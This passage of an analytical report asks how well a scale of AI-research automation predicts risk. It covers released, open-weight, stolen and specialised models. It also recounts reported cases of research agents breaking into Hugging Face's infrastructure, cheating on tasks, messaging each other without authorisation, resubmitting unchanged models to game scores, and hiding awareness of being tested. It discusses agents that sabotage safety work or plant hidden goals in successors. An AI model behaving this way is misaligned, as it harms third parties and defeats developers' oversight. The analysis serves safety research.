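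People's decisions created much of the opportunity for the break-in. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to find out what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. One of its teams had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running on these tests.

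### Capability and disposition

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The incident gives some support to the idea that agents' dispositions get worse as they become more capable. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, a habit OpenAI thinks grew out of training agents to work in teams.

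Stage 3 requires teamwork and persistence, so training for the set may also teach agents some undesirable behaviour. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Of the 898 problems in the test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed on their message board. Separate research published on Anthropic's alignment blog found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

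Yet equally capable agents can behave very differently. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on such problems. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ChatGPT product. The model's parameters, and therefore *s*, are the same in both settings. During the incident itself, some agents read the others' messages and refused to take part.

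Disposition can also improve from one model to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on its investigation of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. One of the problems it had examined, biased reasoning, had decreased across its production models over time. Anthropic suspects newer training environments caused the decrease.

A hundredfold difference within one stage is a serious problem for indexing. An analyst who knows *s* can estimate what research agents could do, but has to look at their training and working conditions to estimate what they will do. Building a standard set of safeguards into the rule would make the same stage mean about the same risk wherever those safeguards were in place, but in July safeguards differed even within OpenAI.

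The hundredfold figure is not very reassuring either, because it covers one kind of behaviour in a test that OpenAI designed after the event. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. Developers evidently can't yet measure disposition well enough to rely on a low reading.

### How a flaw reaches the next generation

A research agent's mistake can outlast its project if it gets trained into a model. Suppose agents write scoring rules for a training environment that unintentionally give slightly higher marks to reports that sound confident. The successor learns to overstate its results. When it becomes the research agent, it reads its own experiments too favourably and writes scoring rules that encourage the same habit in the next model, again without anyone intending it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the developer may never detect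 such a flaw, and that removing it requires costly retraining.

A research agent could pass a hidden aim to its successors in the same way. Clymer and colleagues describe a misaligned agent that generates large amounts of artificial training data and embeds goals or dangerous knowledge in it. The agent might also falsify the results of safety experiments, or keep quiet about another model's bad behaviour when its developer asks it to grade that model. The aim could also come from an outsider. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a research agent could subtly influence future systems.

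How long a flaw survives depends on whether the rounds of checks are independent. If three generations each go through an independent round that catches the flaw 80 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets through all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If the developer repeats the same tests, a flaw that got past them once will probably do so again, and the chance stays close to 20 per cent. When agents write both the training data and the tests, the same blind spot can affect both.

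A misaligned agent would probably find it hard to deliberately pass a hidden aim to its successor. Like its developer, it would have no reliable way to give a new model exactly the goals it wants. A more capable successor with different goals might also threaten the agent that built it. The agent's data would be only part of what the successor learned from. Accidental flaws can be passed on without a plan or a stable aim, so they seem the more likely problem, at least through stage 3.

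### A fixed test in a shorter cycle

Faster research leaves less time to find these flaws. A developer might take 24 weeks to develop each generation of models and then four weeks to test it. If AI halves the development time three times, to three weeks, the test will still take four weeks.

| Development | Test | Whole cycle | Test's share of the cycle | Increase in pace from skipping the test |
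|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 4 weeks | 28 weeks | 14% | 17% |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 25% | 33% |
| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 40% | 67% |
| 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 57% | 133% |

The first halving makes the cycle only 1.75 times as fast, because the test doesn't get any shorter. It also doubles the speed gained by skipping the test, from 17 to 33 per cent. After three halvings, a rival that didn't test could work more than twice as fast as a company that did. The pressure to cut the test therefore grows as research speeds up, even if nobody at the company cares less about safety.

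The developer could avoid the wait by starting on the next generation while testing the last one. At the original pace, the successor would be one-sixth finished when the test results arrived. After one halving, it would be one-third finished. After three halvings, the developer would finish the successor a week before getting the previous model's test results.

Some flaws in a model appear only when it is used. If a flaw takes 12 weeks of internal use to appear, a developer on a 28-week release cycle learns about it 16 weeks before the next model is ready. On a 10-week cycle, the successor will already have been in use for two weeks and may have the same flaw.

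Agents can write and run tests too, so the four weeks might also shrink. Their tests should work for behaviour that shows up in thousands of short conversations, but will help less with behaviour that appears only over days of independent work, and stage 3 consists of such work.

Regulators and other outsiders would also have less time. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson argues that a burst of AI progress would come just when it is most important to go slowly. Clymer and colleagues say most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Two years covers fewer than four generations on a 28-week cycle and more than ten on a 10-week cycle. How short the cycles could get depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further research.

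### Agents that do safety research

The same agents could also speed up AI safety work. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers as much. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already described in *A3* (2026) an agent that reduced some safety failures with very little human help.

A more extensive test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about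 half an hour on one processor, checked the score and tried again.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would score 0.75. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five such tests, so a method got zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

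The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

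Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The scoring made this a severe handicap, since an idea got a zero if any one test showed no improvement. An agent that got a zero could find out why and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks for side effects and scored above zero.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and selecting the best favours lucky scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. That couldn't explain the gap on deception, but it could change which result comes out ahead when scores are close. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

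People also chose the failures and the tests, so this was stage 2 work. Within those limits the agents needed little guidance, and 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

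They also tested a case closer to that of a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the audit covered only the same ten failures, so it gives little evidence about any others the early version might have had.

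### Whether safety research can keep up

Lermen expects automation to help capability research more than safety research. Capability research has clear scores. A model can't fake the ability to solve a hard maths problem, but it can fake good behaviour if it detects that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1 per cent of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of test awareness in 29 per cent. Some alignment questions have no score, such as what a model should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

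The August study is good evidence that agents can speed up safety research when a benchmark exists. It doesn't refute Lermen's concern, much of which Chen and colleagues share. Agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Observing failures that appear only over days of work requires long, expensive runs, so Chen and colleagues think alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

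The size of the gap depends on how much of each kind of research has a usable score. Suppose AI makes scorable work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If 80 per cent of capability research and half of safety research are scorable, the speedups are

capability: 1 / (0.08 + 0.20) = 3.6
safety: 1 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 1.8

Safety researchers would get nearly twice as much done per year but only half as much per generation of models, because new generations would arrive 3.6 times as fast. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

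A developer could make up for some of this by moving agents from capability research to safety research. Cost is unlikely to prevent this, since the agents in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers received $150. So the balance between capability and safety research depends partly on how the developer assigns its agents, which *s* does not determine.

The gap could also change from stage to stage. As long as agents are much better at engineering than at research judgment, safety research benefits less from them, because more of it depends on judgment. By stage 4 the agents would have that judgment too, but people would still need to decide whether to trust the agents' conclusions about safety.

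### Two kinds of risk and a test of understanding

Clymer and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants to divide the risks of automated AI research into two categories. The first covers risks from automation itself, such as weaker oversight, sabotage of safety work and agents using computing power for unauthorised purposes. The second covers risks from rapid improvement, when safety measures and governments fall behind new capabilities and when those capabilities spread through theft or copying.

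Each category has its own threshold. A developer reaches the first when losing its agents would reduce research productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues say developers may never reach the second.

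They describe the first threshold as the point where agents "automate most internal research and engineering", which sounds like stage 3 or 4, but a developer might reach it sooner. If coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, as Kwa estimated, losing the agents would cut the company's output by more than half, while laying off half the staff would cut it by about half, assuming output is proportional to staff. On these rough figures, Anthropic has already passed the first threshold, even though its people still direct the research.

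The two categories are also a problem for a single scale, since automation and pace may not rise together. To predict the risk from successors, *s* would have to capture both how much of the work people still understand and how quickly capabilities are rising.

For the risks of automation, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect when agents seriously misuse computing power. For the risks of rapid improvement, they recommend telling governments promptly about new catastrophic risks and protecting AI software from theft.

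A developer can easily claim to understand its own systems, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing such claims with comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis examination. The researchers could not use AI to answer. Between them, they would need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly and know the results well. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If the researchers failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

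The auditors could check a sample. If people don't understand a quarter of a company's research projects, the chance that 17 random audits find at least one such project is

1 − 0.75¹⁷ = 0.99

At a failure rate of 5 per cent, reaching the same confidence takes 90 audits. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but bad at finding a single dangerous project. If one project in a thousand contains a planted flaw, 17 random audits have less than a 2 per cent chance of selecting it. An audit of that project could still miss the flaw, because the people responsible might fully understand the design without having noticed it.

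Audits would also conflict with full automation. A developer that has to keep people who can explain its important research will eventually go slower than its agents could. In stage 5, some of the most valuable results might be ones that nobody at the company could explain. Under these rules, the company could not release a model that depended on those results, while a competitor without audits could.

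## How risk changes from released, copied and specialised systems

Most AI systems never do AI research. They answer customers' questions, run as downloaded copies on users' own machines, or do one narrow job such as predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold can't write training code, so it has no stage on the five-stage scale. To apply indexing to such systems, an analyst has to let *s* stand for the progress of the leading developers' research agents, and then ask how well that progress predicts the risk from these other systems.

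### What outsiders can test

Outside testers often get a model only around the time it goes on sale, when the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. The same delay leaves a larger gap between public and internal models when progress is faster. Suppose a developer releases each model three months after its staff start using it. If its models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the frontier's recent pace, the public model is about 4 points behind the internal one. At 30 points a year, it is 7.5 points behind.

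The delay may also grow. Once a model speeds up its developer's research, the company may gain more from using computing time for research agents than from selling it to customers. Selling access also lets competitors train their own models on the model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI notes that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three such models, so a gap between internal and public models has been observed, though its continued growth is a prediction.

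Tests of a public model can mislead outsiders in another way. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka distinguishes between automating the work of a model, a researcher, a company and a whole economy. He thinks the company has the most control over its own acceleration. It knows where its researchers lose time, can record what they do at their keyboards, and can train models to take over those steps. A model trained this way might speed the company up a great deal and still be bad at independent research. Anyone who tested only its independent research would then underestimate the company's pace. Paleka wrote in 2025 that there were no public studies of a whole company, and METR's assessment has since begun to fill that gap.

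### Skills that have to wait

Paleka's main prediction is that for a year or two, public models will be "severely underelicited" at tasks unrelated to AI research, meaning that they will do much worse than they could if developers put in the effort. He assumes that every company serious about winning the race wants to automate its own researchers' work first. In his view, as long as extra effort keeps making research faster, other skills matter only for raising money and earning revenue. The industry is small and can pursue only a few priorities, so the best people work on whatever helps AI research.

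Once AI companies have automated their own research, it makes sense for them to automate other work quickly. Programmers would have seen AI get steadily better at their work for years, while teachers and novelists would see most of the improvement in theirs arrive at once.

This pattern would be bad for indexing. A public model's ability in biology, for example, might hardly change while research agents went from stage 2 to stage 4, then rise steeply while *s* barely moved. An analyst who had worked out the rule for public models during the first period could not use it to predict the rise.

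Paleka offers all this as a guess and allows that reinforcement learning may eventually start to improve skills that nobody trained for. Later evidence only partly supports him. Coding has improved very fast, but so have some skills of little use in AI research, such as persuasion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which AI systems' scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, well before anyone had automated AI research.

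Commercial incentives also make it less likely that companies will neglect other work for long. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary jobs will be worth more than automating research. If so, companies that need revenue to buy chips have good reason to train for those jobs now. The skills most likely to lag and then jump would be those that few customers pay for, which probably include some dangerous ones.

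### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model gives its users capabilities that the leading companies had some months earlier, but without those companies' controls. To measure the delay, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months, compared with three in a similar analysis for January 2023 to October 2025.

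At 15 index points a year, four months of progress comes to

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

But Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11. The discrepancy probably comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If the open-weight model must have the higher central estimate, the delay is six months, or 7.5 points at 15 points a year.

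Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the comparison leaves out closed models that no outsider has tested. However, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is, which would push the figures up.

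The delay also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of the index and puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. AISI's estimate for hacking is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it. The upper end comes from simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. On the furniture test, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

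The same level of capability is more dangerous in an open-weight model than in one that a company hosts and monitors. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it without monitoring, which AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Model size limits this risk somewhat. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, as too large to run realistically on a user's own hardware. A criminal group would have to rent or steal machines to run it.

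### When the frontier speeds up

Suppose the frontier doubles its pace from 15 to 30 points a year. If open-weight developers stay four months behind, the gap grows from 5 points to 10 and stays there. If they instead continue at 15 points a year, the gap keeps growing.

| Time since the frontier sped up | Gap if followers stay four months behind | Gap if followers keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|
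| None | 5 points (4 months) | 5 points (4 months) |
| 4 months | 10 points (4 months) | 10 points (4 months) |
| 1 year | 10 points (4 months) | 20 points (8 months) |
| 2 years | 10 points (4 months) | 35 points (14 months) |

The two columns are the same for the first four months because developers who repeat the frontier's progress four months later have not yet reached the point where that progress sped up. During those months, nobody could tell from the index which case they were in.

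If open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier, defenders have as long as before to prepare for each new capability, but twice as much new capability arrives in that time. If followers instead keep their old pace, open-weight models reach any given level when they would have anyway, and defenders who can use the frontier models get much more warning. The greater worry is then the leading company itself, whose lead over everyone else keeps growing.

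A model that is four months behind can also do AI research, so followers with enough machines could get the same boost four months later. They also learn from published work and by distilling the leaders' models. But if the leaders keep their best models to themselves, nobody can distil them. Open-weight developers might also stop publishing their best work. RedMonk finds that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

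So far the followers seem to have kept up with the models on sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress had been faster for about a year by then, yet the delay had not obviously grown. But Raschka compared only public models and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

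### A stolen research agent with few machines

A group that steals a model doesn't have to wait for its release. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks thieves would usually make no money by selling access, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. The thief is more likely to want the model for its own use. A stolen model may be dangerous as a hacking tool on the first day, but how much it helps with AI research depends on what else the thief has.

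METR's Hjalmar Wijk, whose job includes working out which capabilities could lead to catastrophe, has discussed one reason why a lagging group may gain less than a leader. Most developers get part of their progress from other people's ideas. Automating its own research speeds up only the part that a group produces itself:

overall pace = (own share × speedup) + (1 − own share)

Wijk's example is a company that has a tenth of the computing power used for algorithmic research and produces 30 per cent of its own algorithmic progress. If automation makes its research 15 times as fast, its overall pace rises to 0.3 × 15 + 0.7, or 5.2 times the old one. He doubts that this reliance on outside progress matters much for a leading company, which either does most of its own research already or has close rivals that will automate at about the same time. It could matter a lot for a group outside the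 frontier that stole a model and tried to improve it. If the group produced only 5 per cent of its own progress, the same fifteenfold speedup would raise its overall pace to 1.7 times the old one.

A fifteenfold speedup is also optimistic for a group with few machines. A group with 5 per cent of the leader's computing power, divided between agents and experiments in the same way, would have 5 per cent as many artificial researchers and run 5 per cent as many experiments. It would therefore get about 5 per cent as much research done, even with an identical model.

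The thief immediately gains the leader's current level without paying for the training, but then falls behind again. If the leader improves by 30 points a year and the thief by 10, the thief is 20 points behind after a year, which is eight months of progress at the leader's rate. It could avoid this by stealing the next model as well, which takes no research ability. The risk from theft therefore depends on the leader's security as well as on *s*.

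A thief with little computing power could still do harm by frightening the leading company into rushing. Suppose a company expects to need four months to train a much better model, and it learns that a rival has a copy of its current one. The rival will probably need a year to train a better model, but the company can't rule out two months. It may then cut its own testing short to stay ahead, even though the rival is probably far behind. Forethought gives a related reason for protecting models against theft by governments. If the world needed to pause AI development, an incautious state with a stolen model could make it extremely hard to agree on a pause.

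All these arguments assume that the copied model can do most of AI research. Today's models can't, so nobody has yet observed how much a lagging group would gain from one that could.

### Cheaper specialised tools

People who want a specialised scientific model often know their own field better than they know AI. Research agents can supply much of the AI expertise they lack. An agent can clean the data, choose a network design, write the training code and try hundreds of settings, which takes little compute if the model is small.

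Training also gets cheaper. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for AI in general, a training run that costs $900,000 today will cost $100,000 in two years. If AI research goes twice as fast, the cost will fall that far in one year. It is uncertain whether specialised models benefit as much as language models.

The savings don't extend to every cost. Suppose a tool for designing industrial enzymes costs $10 million to make: $2 million for computing, $3 million for AI engineers and $5 million for laboratory measurements to train it on. If research agents cut the computing and engineering costs by 90 per cent, the total falls only to $5.5 million, because the measurements still cost $5 million. If the measurements are already public, the same savings reduce the total from $5 million to $500,000. The effect of better AI research therefore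 depends heavily on what data a field has already published, which is unrelated to *s*.

Skilled people remain scarce too. Someone has to make the enzyme and test whether it works, and a chemist who knows little about AI may not notice when a tool's test scores are misleading.

The same applies to dangerous uses. A cheap design tool, like written advice, would help a novice far less than a group that already had a laboratory and trained staff. Specialised hacking tools depend less on such resources.

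Progress in AI research should therefore be a reasonable guide to how cheaply people can build specialised tools in fields with plenty of data, but it is a poor guide to which of those tools would be dangerous. People can also build strong tools without research agents, as they did with AlphaFold.

### Systems that defend

Better AI research also produces better defences. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* describes Bostrom's argument that the world is vulnerable to destructive technology when many people can get it, no defence exists, and some people want to cause destruction. Defensive systems can remove the second of these conditions even while progress in AI gives more people access to the technology.

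Hugging Face's response to the July attack on it shows that the same model can be a threat or a defence. According to @IT, the company first asked closed frontier models for help, but they refused because of their safeguards. It then used GLM, an open-weight model without those restrictions. A rule that counted every capable open-weight model as added risk would leave out this defensive use.

A defence also has to reach the people it is meant to protect. When a software company fixes a flaw, the fix may be public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

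Suppose users get an update 14 days after the fix for a security flaw becomes public. If an attacker needs 12 days to build a working attack, users are exposed for two days. If AI reduces the 12 days to one, they are exposed for 13. An AI that writes fixes faster can't shorten this period, because the fix already exists. The software company has to deliver updates sooner or keep the fix hidden until it delivers them.

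The strain on defenders was visible in October 2026, when researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He sees reports of overworked response teams as a sign that the system is working, and he expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. If it levels off, much of the world's software will be safer, because attackers can't use flaws that have been fixed. Until then, attackers can choose among flaws that many users haven't fixed.

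Defenders also benefit if they get the best models first. In the earlier example, the frontier's lead grew from 5 points to 10 when its pace doubled and followers stayed four months behind. The larger lead gives defenders a bigger advantage, but only if the leading companies let them use the models.

Biological defence depends more on physical work. A better model might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test, make and deliver it. Paleka thinks, if an engineered pandemic happened before 2030, what the drug industry has built since 2010, including the capacity to make mRNA vaccines, would probably matter much more than the defensive work led by AI companies.

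### Each kind of system on the same scale

The leading developers are in stage 2 and starting on stage 3, so all entries for stages 3 to 5 are argued, not observed. Each entry for stages 1 and 2 is marked as observed or argued. No kind of system is rated "well" in the last column, because at every stage the risk also depends on factors that *s* doesn't include, such as behaviour, access, data and machines.

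| Kind of system | Stages 1 and 2 | Stage 3 | Stages 4 and 5 | How well the set predicts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agents | They gain inside access and act for days without review (observed) | Permissions widen and reviews become rarer | People may be unable to follow the work | Partly: better for what agents can do than for how they behave |
| Successors | Agents write code and training data for them (observed); flaws pass between generations (argued) | Agents choose more of the training methods and tests | New generations may arrive faster than people can test them | Partly: safeguards and testing time also matter |
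| Public models hosted by their developer | Internal models are ahead (observed) | The gap grows; skills unrelated to research may lag | Lagging skills may rise abruptly | Partly: fairly well for coding, badly for skills that developers neglect |
| Open-weight models | They follow public models by about three to seven months, with removable safeguards (observed) | Followers use them to speed up their own research | The delay holds if followers have enough machines, and grows if they don't | Partly: the delay varies by skill and may change |
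| Stolen models | Thieves can use them for hacking (argued) | They speed up a lagging group's research a little | Groups with many machines gain most; leaders may rush | Partly: security and computing power matter as much |
| Specialised systems | People build strong tools where data exist (observed) | Tools need less money and AI expertise | Measurements, materials and laboratory work remain scarce | Partly where data are plentiful, badly elsewhere |
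| Defensive systems | They help investigate attacks (observed) | They find and fix flaws faster | Delivery and manufacturing limit the benefit | Badly: the same advance can raise or lower risk |
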